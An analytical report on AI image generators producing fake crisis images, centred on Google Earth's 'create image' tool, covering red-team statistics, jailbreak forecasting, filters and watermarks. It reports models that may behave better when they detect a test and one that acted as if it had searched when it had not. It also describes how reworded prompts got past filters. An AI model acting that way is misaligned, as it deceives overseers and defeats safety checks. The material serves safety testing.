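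After TIME contacted Google, the company added a small visible watermark that was easy to crop out. A spokesperson said Google had clear policies to protect users and that the videos had always carried SynthID. Van Ess, one of the outsiders who showed what Veo 3 could do, took 28 minutes to make a fake news report about a town replacing its school with a yacht manufacturer. A year later he was the first prominent critic of "create image".

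Some of the predictions about Veo 3 came true quickly. OECD's *Google's Veo 3* (2025), an incident-database entry dated 25 May, classed the model as a hazard because harm was plausible but nobody had reported any. By mid-June, a Veo clip of a television reporter watching a motorcyclist fall into a flooded pothole in Mexico City had gone viral, and some viewers took it for real news (Annie Lab's *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025)). In August, Tariq's *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests* (2025) debunked clips of protests that had never happened. One of the clips still had the logo of Google's video generator.

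### What 191 real cases had in common

Google also had data on what forgers do. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, analysed 191 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, Google.org and Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online threats. Two of them independently read each report and recorded the tactics and, where possible, who was responsible and why.

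In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used the generator's capabilities and did not attack the system itself. The exceptions were mostly harmless. In the breakdown by goal, 28 of the 30 uses of tactics such as jailbreaking (getting past a model's restrictions) were research demonstrations.

Marchal and colleagues use "falsification" to mean presenting fabricated events, places or objects as real, which includes fabricated crisis imagery. It made up 12 per cent of reported cases. Of the 27 instances with an identified goal, 14 were attempts to influence public opinion and nine were meant to make money.

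The data also includes undramatic images that a list of catastrophes would miss. Party staff and state-sponsored groups had shared generated scenes of urban decay and homelessness during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and New Zealand. A Republican advertisement showed American national parks as migrant tent cities. Google's own researchers had recorded real uses of both kinds of image two years before journalists used "create image" to make pictures of a homeless encampment and a migrant caravan.

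A launch team should try plain requests first, including requests for dull political scenes, and try clever ways around the filters only after the plain requests fail. Testers should play the roles of campaign workers and people trying to earn advertising money, as well as foreign agents.

A launch team has two reasons to test more than plain requests. First, the cases come from press reports, which favour sensational stories and miss covert operations, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge. They would like companies to pool anonymous reports, as the aviation industry does. Second, people may have used simple methods mainly because they worked. A determined forger will try something else once a company blocks "bomb crater".

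The data ends in March 2024, but the later cases look similar. The pictures of the Mexican pothole, the damaged bridge in Lancaster and the base in Bahrain were all realistic fakes presented as real, and no report on them mentions an attack on a model. Marchal and colleagues did expect generators that take images as input to bring new patterns of misuse, and "Create image" took the map view as its input.

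### Hindsight bias

Most of what people made with "create image" had a published precedent or warning:

| Picture made with "create image" | Earlier precedent or warning |
|---|---|
| Bomb craters and explosions | Smoking bombs in The Verge's test of the Pixel 9 (2024) |
| Floods | Veo 3's refusal to make a fictional hurricane, reported by TIME (2025) |
| Russian missile silo | *Geo-DefakeHop*'s warning about invented military infrastructure (2021) |
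| Migrants at the US border | Advertisement with migrant tent cities, recorded by Marchal and colleagues (2024) |
| Homeless encampment in Los Angeles | Campaign images of homelessness, also recorded by Marchal and colleagues |
| Suspicious warehouse in Georgia | Veo 3 video of an election worker shredding ballots, made by TIME (2025) |
| US Capitol surrounded by data centres | No close precedent in these works |

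This comparison makes prediction look easier than it was, because anyone who draws it up now knows what to look for and can ignore every warning about misuse that never happened. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate how predictable a past event was hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who had been told how it ended, even if the ending was false, judged that ending to have been more likely than people who had been told nothing did.

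But hindsight bias can't explain van Ess's results, because he typed his requests on the evening of the launch, before anybody had shown that they would work. The newsrooms that followed him had his example, but they thought of most of their scenes themselves.

Hindsight is more of a problem for claims about harm than for claims about what people can make. Van Ess predicted correctly that the tool would draw a nuclear plant in Iran, but nobody has shown that such a picture would have caused a panic. A launch team should be able to foresee what people can make with a tool, but it deserves more sympathy for misjudging the effects.

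### Tools that help people imagine harms

Unlike Van Ess, who has years of practice, most product teams have never practiced foreseeing misuse. Several research groups have built tools to help developers think of harms, and published detailed evaluations of two of them.

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) starts with a grid whose rows are groups of people a system might affect and whose columns are ways the system might go wrong. Each cell becomes an unfinished sentence. One describes a harmless post that the system wrongly labels as toxic, and breaks off at "you may be harmed because". Paid online workers and the language model GPT-3 then complete the sentences.

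The researchers tried this on five imaginary systems, including one for hiring and one for diagnosing disease, and got 4,113 completed sentences. They judged only 7 per cent of them to be meaningless or irrelevant. The workers and GPT-3 each found harms that the other missed. For a system that checks workplace messages for abusive language, each source alone found about 14 kinds of harm per affected group, and together they found 19. Nine experts then looked at the results, and all of them saw harms that made sense but that they doubted they would have thought of.

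However, Buçinca and colleagues designed the tool for systems that malfunction, and they say it isn't built to find malicious use. A map team would need to replace the columns of errors with a list of abuses. The team would also have to sort through thousands of suggestions, and one of the experts worried that the real work would be "going through and filtering out" suggestions to find the harms worth acting on.

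*Farsight* (2024) presents a tool that shows developers news reports of related incidents while they write instructions for a language model. The tool also suggests possible uses, grouped as intended, high-stakes or misuse. The full version adds an editable tree of uses, affected people and harms.

In the evaluation, 42 Google employees each spent ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser. They then examined a second product with either the full tool, a simpler version, or a written guide based on existing methods. Finally, they spent ten minutes listing the possible harms of an article summariser without help. On average, people who had used the full tool listed 2.4 more harms than they had for the email summariser, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The written guide made almost no difference.

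Seven researchers then rated how likely and how severe the 989 harms were, without knowing who had used which tool. The extra harms did not raise the average on either measure, but a longer list of the same average quality should still contain more of the important harms that a launch team needs to anticipate.

The raters' disagreement is more worrying. People can learn in under an hour to produce more ideas, but even specialists barely agreed on which ones to take seriously. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Three of them rated the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage a journalist's reputation as 1, 4 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 4.

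A team testing a generator can avoid much of this argument by trying the ideas out. Trying 200 suggestions five times each, at two minutes an attempt, would take about 33 hours. But the ideas have to be specific enough to try. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool that tells a language model to explain how each risk would come about, and gives "Creates bias in the system" as an example of a bad answer. For a map, "spreads misinformation" would be just as useless, but a tester can immediately type a request for a bomb crater beside a real hospital.

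Past incidents are a good source of such requests. *Farsight* took its news reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that now includes TIME's article on Veo 3. Participants rated the news reports lower than the tool's other features because some of the incidents had little to do with their product. *RiskLens* (2026) also addresses the problem of applying past incidents to new systems.

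### Did the imagined harms ever happen?

Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor *Farsight* checked whether the harms people imagined later occurred. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) couldn't check this either, because its classroom teams filled in assessment forms for imaginary video chatbots. These studies show that structured methods produce more ideas, but not how accurate those ideas are.

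Researchers could test this foresight by asking 20 product teams to each write down 30 possible misuses before launch and seal the list. Two years later, independent researchers would compare the lists with recorded incidents and calculate what share of the listed misuses happened and what share of the real ones a team had listed. If teams had foreseen 90 per cent of the real misuses, companies could no longer say that only a public release reveals them, whereas a figure of 40 per cent would make OpenAI's argument for learning from use look strong. Asking a current language model to predict the misuse of old products couldn't replace this test, because its training data probably includes accounts of what happened.

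Until someone does this, the evidence on surprises is anecdotal. OpenAI was surprised that people used GPT-3 to write spam for dubious medical products. Marchal and colleagues describe a seemingly new form of harassment in which people cloned actors' voices and used them to read out the actors' home addresses. Activists also recreated the voices of children and adults killed in school shootings to lobby Congress. A team launching a voice generator might well have listed fraud and the impersonation of politicians but missed both of these uses.

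Imagined harms can also be far-fetched. For a mathematics tutor, *Farsight* suggested that scammers might use it to explain complex investment schemes to their victims. Some participants found this realistic, while others thought it useless. Even sensible warnings can be wrong about what will catch on. Critics of AI video feared riots and election fraud, but the clips that fooled many people in mid-2025 included the Mexican pothole and a kangaroo trying to board a plane.

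A false alarm takes ten minutes of a team's time if it only leads to a test, but users lose much more if the team responds by blocking every request that resembles it. Teams can therefore test for a wide range of imagined misuses, provided they are stricter about what they forbid.

The record suggests that a team can foresee most kinds of pictures people will try to make with an image editor, because forgers reuse old ideas. The team will find it much harder to foresee how often people will try, which fake will spread, and how people will use a kind of tool with no close predecessor. "Create image" had several predecessors, so its misuse is a poor example of the kind that only a public release could reveal.

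### Failing to imagine a misuse or launching anyway

A team can fail to foresee a foreseeable misuse. If nobody at Google Earth thought of bomb craters, the team needed different people or better methods. More brainstorming would not have helped if somebody did think of them and the launch went ahead anyway.

Google considered the risk of misinformation from Veo 3 and released the model anyway. In the technical paper that came with the model, Google argued that the risk was limited because small errors marked the videos as "clearly fake" and the model tended to produce cinematic shots with frequent cuts. Outsiders could test both claims. TIME's videos did contain noticeable errors, which partly supported Google's argument, but several experts thought the clips could still cause unrest with a misleading caption.

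Google has published nothing like this for "create image". It kept the generated pictures out of the main map, which suggests that someone had worried about users confusing them with real views. Google mentioned misinformation and "harmful topics" in its first defence, but only after the criticism had started.

The Earth team may also not have known what others at Google knew. Researchers at DeepMind and Jigsaw had studied fabricated events, yet several Google employees in the *Farsight* study said they had never tried to envision harms before. One said, "This is not something I would think of when developing AI products." *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) looks at whether memorable stories can engage practitioners with the same attitude in responsible AI ("RAI") work.

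Documents dated before 30 July would settle the matter. A list of risks would show whether anyone had thought of fake attacks, and a test log would show whether anyone had typed "bomb crater" and seen the result. Notes from the launch decision would show who accepted the risk and why. The filter's rules on launch day would also help, since a failed rule against craters would suggest poor engineering. If there was no such rule, investigators would need the other documents to tell whether the team overlooked the risk or chose to accept it.

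Missing documents would prove little, because staff may avoid writing down a problem they can't fix. One *Farsight* participant said that learning about possible misuses was "adding anxiety", because little could be done about them. Companies could remove this ambiguity by requiring every team to list possible misuses before launch and record a decision beside each one. If "bomb crater beside a hospital" were on Google's list with no safeguard against it, the entry would name the person who decided to launch anyway.

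## How much testing is enough, and what result should stop a launch?

Suppose "bomb crater beside a hospital" had been on Google's list, and a tester had tried it 30 times in different wordings and languages. A tool that lets through one such request in 20 would still refuse all 30 about a fifth of the time, yet many managers would have called 30 refusals a pass. A clean result therefore means little until someone works out how many failures the test could have missed.

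### What a clean test can prove

Call the true failure rate p, meaning the chance that any one attempt produces a forbidden picture. The chance that one attempt produces nothing forbidden is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent attempts all do so is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a clean run became a one-in-20 fluke, which means solving

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so np is about 3 and

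p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, if n attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. If the rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of n attempts would finish without a failure. This doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 3/n.

For the 30 attempts at the hospital, the limit is about 10 per cent. For the 900-attempt grid in the test plan for a satellite map, it would be 0.33 per cent if the attempts were independent. They are not quite independent, because the grid has only 180 different prompts. If each prompt tends to work either every time or never, the repeats add almost no information, and the limit is closer to 3/180, or 1.7 per cent.

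Drug safety specialists have used this rule for decades. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect, and specialists can also apply it to subgroups such as one age group. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before trusting a result of zero. Image tests need the same check, because if an automatic grader detects only half of the forbidden pictures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

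*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public sets of harmful requests for language models. It calculates that a model that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts would still get a perfect score 73 per cent of the time on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT and 59 per cent of the time on the 520 prompts of AdvBench. Getting the chance of a false pass below 5 per cent takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest set the paper reviews has 2,100.

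### The 0.00 per cent for extremism

By this rule, the "0.00%" failure rate that OpenAI reports for both Images 2.5 models on extremism is much weaker evidence than it seems. The percentages could have come from as few as 39 prompts (for Sunburst, 33 safe pictures and 6 blocked ones), which is too few to justify two decimal places.

The card's failure rate of 2.56 per cent for the older model suggests one failure in 39 prompts, though any multiple of 39 would fit too. If there were 39 prompts, the older model's true failure rate could be as high as about 12 per cent. The new models had no failures, but their true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, so the apparent improvement could easily be luck. With 78 prompts, the limit for the new models would be just under 4 per cent.

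Wrongdoing is Sunburst's worst category, with a failure rate of 2.86 per cent. By the same kind of guess, that would be seven failures in 245 prompts, for which the upper limit is a little over 5 per cent. If both guesses are right, the model could still be worse at extremism, its best category in the card, than at wrongdoing. OpenAI warns that the varying sample sizes affect precision, but it could have prevented the misreading by printing the number of prompts and an upper limit beside each percentage.

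### Three billion images a week

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people were making more than 3 billion images a week with the company's tools in early September. Counting each image as one request, if one request in a million sought a fake picture of an attack or disaster, and 1 per cent of those requests succeeded, there would be more than 3,000 attempts and 30 successful fakes a week.

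Both rates are assumptions, and the 1 per cent comes from Sunburst's overall result on prompts about other things. A clean run of 39 can't rule out a success rate of 7 per cent, which would turn the 30 fakes into more than 200. The share of requests seeking such pictures would also change from week to week. More people will want a picture of a burning refinery when a war has just started, which is also when it does most harm.

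Even an accurate count would give all 30 pictures equal weight. Most would probably have no effect. But a single fake picture of the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market, and another, of a damaged bridge in Lancaster, delayed 32 trains. For harms like these, a launch team needs to know the likelihood that anyone gets a convincing picture at the wrong moment, and an average over thousands of requests doesn't show that.

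### What a fixed set of prompts misses

The arithmetic behind the rule of three also applies to a persistent forger. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the forger has an even chance of getting at least one picture in 69 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in about 300. "Create image" allowed a couple of free pictures a day, so 300 attempts would take five months. With a paid account or a hundred free ones, they might take a day or two.

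Companies usually report the average result of one attempt. Sunburst's rate of 1.09 per cent would grow to about 10 per cent for someone who reworded a request ten times, if each rewording had the same independent chance of getting through. OpenAI came close to measuring this when it repeated its prompts for Images 2.0 in thinking mode. But it published the share of pictures that got through and left out how many prompts had got through at least once, which is the only number a forger would care about.

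A fixed set of single requests also misses cases where a user refines an image over several turns. OpenAI advertises that Images 2.5 keeps earlier changes consistent as users add new ones, which helps forgers as well as designers.

People also learn from refusals and from one another. In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced a way to share a picture's prompt so that others can reuse it with their own photographs, and linked to a prompt for 1980s-style portraits that was already going viral. A prompt that gets around the filter could spread the same way. Thousands of people would then be using the best attack anyone had found, and the average success rate in the original test would no longer describe their results.

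### Forecasting rare failures

A team can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each prompt came to working. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a language model may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the share of attempts that succeed. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so they study how the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows.

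They found that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the best prompt's success rate shrinks towards zero by roughly the same proportion. The method fits this pattern to the ten most successful prompts in a test and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

An invented example for a map shows how it works. Suppose the best of 100 prompts typically produces a fake crater 1 per cent of the time and the best of 1,000 does so 5 per cent of the time. The natural logarithms of these rates are −4.6 and −3.0, so the logarithm has shrunk by 35 per cent. Shrinking it by 35 per cent twice more gives the forecasts:

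| Number of prompts | Success rate of the best prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 5% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 14% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 28% | Forecast |

No prompt in the test worked more than one time in 20, but the team would learn that, among 100,000 different requests, it should expect one that works more than one time in four.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 5 per cent could mean anything from one success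 in 200 attempts to one in two, but such a forecast is still far better than concluding from a test with no failures that the risk is zero.

The forecasts extended to at most about 1,000 times the number of prompts tested. That range can be enough even for a service with billions of users, because only requests for crisis images matter here. Assuming 3,000 of these requests a week, the yearly total is 156,000, which is 156 times the size of a 1,000-prompt test and therefore within the range.

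Jones and colleagues mostly read the probabilities directly from the language model, but a map team with an image generator would probably have to make the pictures. Running 1,000 prompts 100 times each would produce 100,000 pictures, which only software could grade. The forecasts also assume that later users write the same kinds of prompts as the testers and don't adapt to refusals. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt, so the forecast is probably too low for a determined forger.

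### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since tried to predict failures from real user conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it. After the release, they ran the same grader on real traffic to check the predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

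When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. This is a problem for the system cards, because prompts chosen to be difficult may be a poor guide to what happens after a launch.

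Replayed conversations also look less like tests. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the runs in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. A model may behave better than usual when it detects a test, so a generator with a reasoning mode could appear safer on a list of obviously harmful requests than it is in real use.

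But the replay was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from one version to the next. It also greatly underestimated one behavior, in which some models used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had run a search. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

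Rare failures are harder to catch. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. A service that makes 3 billion images a week would have 300 failures a week if one occurred in every 10 million images.

The biggest obstacle for a new feature like "create image" is that it has no past requests to replay. Google could have used requests from people who had uploaded satellite views to Gemini, but Williams and colleagues warn that their results may not hold when a product gains a new kind of ability. They also left out conversations with attached files, which are most like an image edit. Their method is best suited to a new version of an existing product.

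Companies can also test with simulated users. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank has its customer service agents talk to simulated customers before real ones. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes, and the tests caught software faults that would have broken the service. These tests check for errors, and Nubank still relies on live trials for the final decision. By the rule of three, 100 conversations without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent. That is good enough for finding a broken tool, but a forger could succeed even if the failure rate were much lower.

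### The Washington Post's podcasts

None of these methods helps if a bad result can't stop the launch. In December 2025 the Washington Post released "Your Personal Podcast", which used AI to turn its journalism into audio programmes for individual listeners. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025), an article on the news site Semafor, reported that in three rounds of internal tests, the newsroom's testers judged between 68 and 84 per cent of the scripts unpublishable.

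The review concluded that more small changes to the AI's instructions were unlikely to help much "without introducing more risk". The product review team recommended the release anyway. It planned to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom and label the podcasts as a work in progress. After the launch, staff found invented and misattributed quotations, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own.

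Nobody was trying to misuse the podcasts, so this case concerns errors, but it is an unusually clear example of a test without a release gate. The rule of three and forecasting methods were irrelevant because a failure rate above two-thirds is too high to pass at any plausible sample size.

In the Post's defence, the review told testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, to give the company the fullest list of problems. The failure rate therefore overstates how many scripts had serious errors, and the test was designed to find faults rather than to decide on a launch. A Post spokesperson said that the podcasts were still in "Beta" and that this was how companies build digital products. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reported that the newspaper planned to keep publishing them.

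The defence would be stronger if the Post had run a second test, with a stated pass mark, to measure how many scripts contained a false quotation. Tani mentions no such test. A beta label does little for someone falsely quoted in the podcast, just as a watermark does little for people who live where a fake image shows a bomb crater.

### Choosing the threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe harms, sets formal thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that the models did not reach the highest level, "Critical", for cybersecurity. The Images 2.5 card compares the generators with the "High" thresholds for biology and cybersecurity. For violence, politics and the other ordinary categories, it reports failure rates but no maximum acceptable rate, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI had a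 limit or how close 1.09 per cent came to it.

A launch team can set a maximum failure rate based on the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose a map company expects 1,000 attempts a week to fake an attack or disaster and can tolerate one success a week. The maximum failure rate is then one in 1,000, and by the rule of three the team needs about 3,000 test attempts without a failure to show that the tool meets it. At two minutes each, that is 100 hours of work. The test grows to 9,000 attempts if the company expects 3,000 a week, and to 3 million if it expects a million. At that size, the team would do better to change the design, for instance by having the tool produce only drawings.

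The expected number of attempts is a guess before launch, but someone has to write it down to do the calculation. Monitoring can later show whether it was right.

The team should compare the threshold with the upper limit on the failure rate, not with the observed rate. If the threshold is 1 per cent, 39 clean attempts are too few to show that the feature meets it, because the upper limit is still 7 per cent. The team needs about 300 clean attempts. One failure doesn't have to end the test, but it raises the number of attempts required by more than half, because the upper limit is then about 4.7/n, where n is the number of attempts. If engineers fix that failure, the team should retest with new prompts.

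### Failures that should stop a launch at any rate

Some failures are so serious that tolerating them at any rate seems wrong. Few people would accept a company's decision to allow one sexual image of a child per week. For a map service, the obvious example of such a failure is a realistic picture of an attack on a real hospital in a current war.

No test can prove that a failure rate is zero, so a rule that demands zero can only mean stopping the launch if testers find any failure. By itself, this rule rewards companies for testing less. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, a team that makes 100 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures, while a team that makes 3,000 has only a 5 per cent chance. The rule therefore needs a minimum number of attempts, set by someone outside the launch team.

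A rule that any prohibited output in testing stops a launch would keep almost every image generator off the market, because a skilled tester with enough time will usually find a way to produce some.

It is better to base the decision on how much effort a failure takes to produce. If a plain request produces the hospital picture, the launch stops, regardless of the average across all the other prompts. If it takes a specialist two days and 300 rewordings, the team counts it as one failure and compares the total number of failures with the threshold. The rule is strictest for failures that casual users could produce, because a new button adds the most risk among them. It would have stopped the launch of "create image", since van Ess needed only one sentence.

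Once a prompt that took a specialist two days to find is public, anyone can use it, which weakens the distinction between a specialist's attack and a plain request. After launch, the company can treat any working prompt that appears online as a plain request and keep the ability to switch the feature off until the filter blocks that prompt.

### Who can stop a launch

At the Post, the people responsible for journalistic standards were not the ones who recommended the release. The head of standards called the errors "frustrating for all of us", and one editor wrote on the staff messaging system that the company should withdraw the tool immediately. Neither appears to have had the power to withdraw it. The product side, which had strong reasons to launch, also judged whether the problems were serious enough to wait.

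A map company could have its product team, investigators and emergency services agree on the threshold for stopping a launch before testing starts. The product team knows how many people will use the feature, and investigators and emergency services know what one convincing fake can do. Neither group should be able to change the threshold after seeing the results. The authority to stop the launch should belong to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch date.

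A safety officer who can block a launch may be too cautious, since they are more likely to be embarrassed by a bad launch than by a blocked one. The chief executive should therefore be able to overrule the officer's decision, but only in writing, with the test results attached.

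## Can filters and labels contain fabricated crisis images?

Stopping a launch helps little unless the team can fix the problems testers found. When Google withdrew "create image", it promised "stronger guardrails". It had already defended the feature by citing two safeguards, filters that block harmful requests and marks that let people recognise the pictures afterwards. Testers reported failures in both within days, but better engineering could fix only some of them.

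### The planner and the hoaxer

A council's flood planner who wants to show residents their street under a metre of water can type the same sentence as a hoaxer who wants a picture to post during a storm. Both get the same image, so a filter can't distinguish the planner from the hoaxer by checking the request or the image.

Google had already dealt with a version of this problem in Google Maps. AFP's *Google Maps deletes AI photos of Austrian landmarks after climate change* (2024) describes dozens of pictures that the activist group Letzte Generation (Last Generation) altered with AI and posted there to campaign about climate change. They showed the Danube dried up and Alpine peaks without snow in an imagined 2070. The activists did not seem to want anyone to believe the river was already dry, but Google deleted the pictures because its rules for Maps ban content that "does not accurately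 represent a location".

That rule is easy to enforce because nobody has to work out why a person posted a picture. But Google built "create image" to make the kind of picture the rule prohibits.

Checking who users are might help more than asking their purpose, since a hoaxer can claim to be a planner. A company could reserve realistic disaster scenes for accounts it has verified as belonging to councils, emergency services or engineering firms, and give everyone else drawings. Someone with a verified account could still misuse a picture, but the company would know which account had made it.

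### What a stricter filter costs

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which accompanied the March launch of a new image generator in ChatGPT, gives figures on the drawbacks of refusing more requests. OpenAI used its policies to generate thousands of artificial conversations, some with uploaded images, and scored the system separately on avoiding unsafe output and on not refusing legitimate requests.

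OpenAI first tested the system with filters on the prompt and the output. It then let the chat model, which talks to the user and passes requests to the generator, refuse requests as well.

| | Filters only | Filters and chat refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Score for avoiding unsafe output | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Score for not over-refusing | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Unsafe outputs per 1,000 cases | 31 | 25 |
| Wrongful refusals per 1,000 cases | 101 | 170 |

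For every 1,000 cases, the chat refusals prevented six unsafe outputs, a reduction of about a fifth, but added 69 wrongful refusals, an increase of about two-thirds.

Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the harm. If the six were sexual images of children, any company should accept it. For pictures of flooded streets, it also depends on the ratio of planners to hoaxers. With 200 legitimate requests for every hoaxer's request, a filter with these rates would refuse about 2,300 legitimate requests for each fake it prevented. Most ordinary users would probably be refused less often than these figures suggest, because tests of over-refusal tend to use requests that look suspicious.

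OpenAI was trying to refuse fewer requests at the time. Its head of model behaviour wrote that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, on the newsletter reservoirsamples, that the company was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at real-world harm. OpenAI's later card for Images 2.5 reports how many forbidden images its safeguards blocked and how many they missed, but has no score for how often they refused acceptable requests. A map company that wanted to use the generator would have to ask OpenAI how many planners the safeguards would turn away, or measure this itself.

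### What got past Google's filter

BBC Verify's tests suggest that Google Earth had a filter that didn't work well, whereas Van Ess's "nothing was refused" seems to imply that it had none. According to Deepfake Watch, the BBC's journalists found that slightly vaguer requests got past the block on harmful topics. Malwarebytes' *Online backlash ends in Google rolling back Google Earth AI tool* (2026) similarly describes journalists adjusting basic prompts.

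If rewording the request was enough to get past the filter, the filter probably screened the request more than the picture. Tanks in Kyiv look the same however the user asked for them, so a check on the finished image should have caught them. Either Google Earth had no such check or the check didn't cover tanks.

Google could fix this by training a classifier on aerial pictures of craters, fires and military vehicles, and running it on every image before the user sees it. Vague wording would then matter much less, but the classifier would also block the flood planner's picture because it is identical to the hoaxer's.

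### Checks on place, date and live events

A generator inside a map is easier to filter because the software has the location shown on the screen. It could also look up what is happening there. Weather services publish flood warnings, geological surveys report earthquakes soon after they occur, and news agencies report air strikes. A filter could use this information to block realistic images of damage in places where people already expect damage.

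A map generator connected to an earthquake feed could refuse to draw damage near a quake for a day or two. This might help because fake images can appear soon after a real earthquake, as the one of the railway bridge in Lancaster did.

Suppose a map generator gets 10,000 requests for pictures of flooded streets in a week, 50 of them from hoaxers. Hoaxers want places where a flood is believable, so 40 of their requests are for areas under a flood warning, compared with only 200 of the other 9,950. Refusing to generate realistic floods in those areas would stop 80 per cent of the hoaxers' requests and about 2 per cent of everyone else's, though some of those 200 might come from emergency planners with an urgent reason to ask. A filter based only on the wording of requests would have to refuse nearly all of them or nearly none. These numbers are invented, and a real team would need to use its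 own records.

A forger could get around the filter by making the pictures before a storm and saving them until it hits. The filter also can't help when a forger invents an event in a place where nothing is happening. This was the case at the Pentagon when a fake image of an explosion there moved the stock market, and a fake image of a nuclear plant in Iran could cause alarm without any breaking news. In a war, reliable reports of a strike may arrive hours after the first fakes.

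Dates in the request are even less useful. A filter might allow a flood "in 2070" because it is obviously imaginary, but the date doesn't appear in the picture, so a hoaxer can caption it "this morning".

Google Earth's filter doesn't seem to have made much use of location. The tool drew a crater beside a hospital in Gaza and tanks in Kyiv, though both places would have been on any list of current war zones.

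### Visible marks, SynthID and C2PA

As a fallback, Google marked pictures that got past the filter. The simplest mark is a visible one, such as the Gemini logo that Tech Brew saw on images from Google Earth. Viewers can notice it without any software or knowledge of watermarks, but a forger can crop it out.

SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, is harder to remove. One neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels and another, trained alongside it, looks for the resulting pattern. Because the signal is in the picture itself, it can remain when the image is copied to a new file. Google designed it to survive screenshots and compression, according to The Next Web, and also claims it survives cropping.

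Companies can also attach a record to an image file, which they usually call Content Credentials. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a technical standard for these records. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* compares them to a digital passport that documents where content came from and what has happened to it since. A digital signature lets software detect tampering. An investigator can learn far more from the record than from a watermark, but the record is also the easiest mark to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without it.

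| What happens to the picture | Visible mark | SynthID | C2PA record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Survives if it is in the frame | Should survive | Lost |
| Crop | Lost if it is outside the crop | Should survive if enough of the picture remains | Survives only if the editing software keeps it |
| Repost | Survives | Should survive ordinary compression | Survives only if the platform keeps it |
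| What a viewer has to do | Look at the picture | Upload it to the right detector | Open the record, if the platform shows it |

Content Credentials can also help verify real pictures. Google's Pixel 10 was the first phone to add them to photographs at capture, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. A satellite company could sign its images in the same way. If an official dismissed a genuine picture of a bombed school as AI, a newsroom could show that the file came from the company and that nobody had changed it. Watermarks on fakes can't provide that proof, because a picture without one may have come from a generator that doesn't add them.

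### Three checks on the Google Earth images

Critics soon reported three failed checks on pictures from "create image". Some of these failures are stronger evidence than others against Google's claim that anyone in doubt could rely on SynthID.

Van Ess ran his pictures through a Google tool that Deepfake Watch calls VerifyAI, and it found no SynthID watermark. This is the most direct test of the watermark, but Deepfake Watch doesn't specify whether he used the original files or altered copies. Google might have failed to add the watermark, the copies might have lost it, or the tool might have missed it. Any of these would be bad for Google's defence, but they need different fixes. Running the untouched files through the same tool would have narrowed down the cause.

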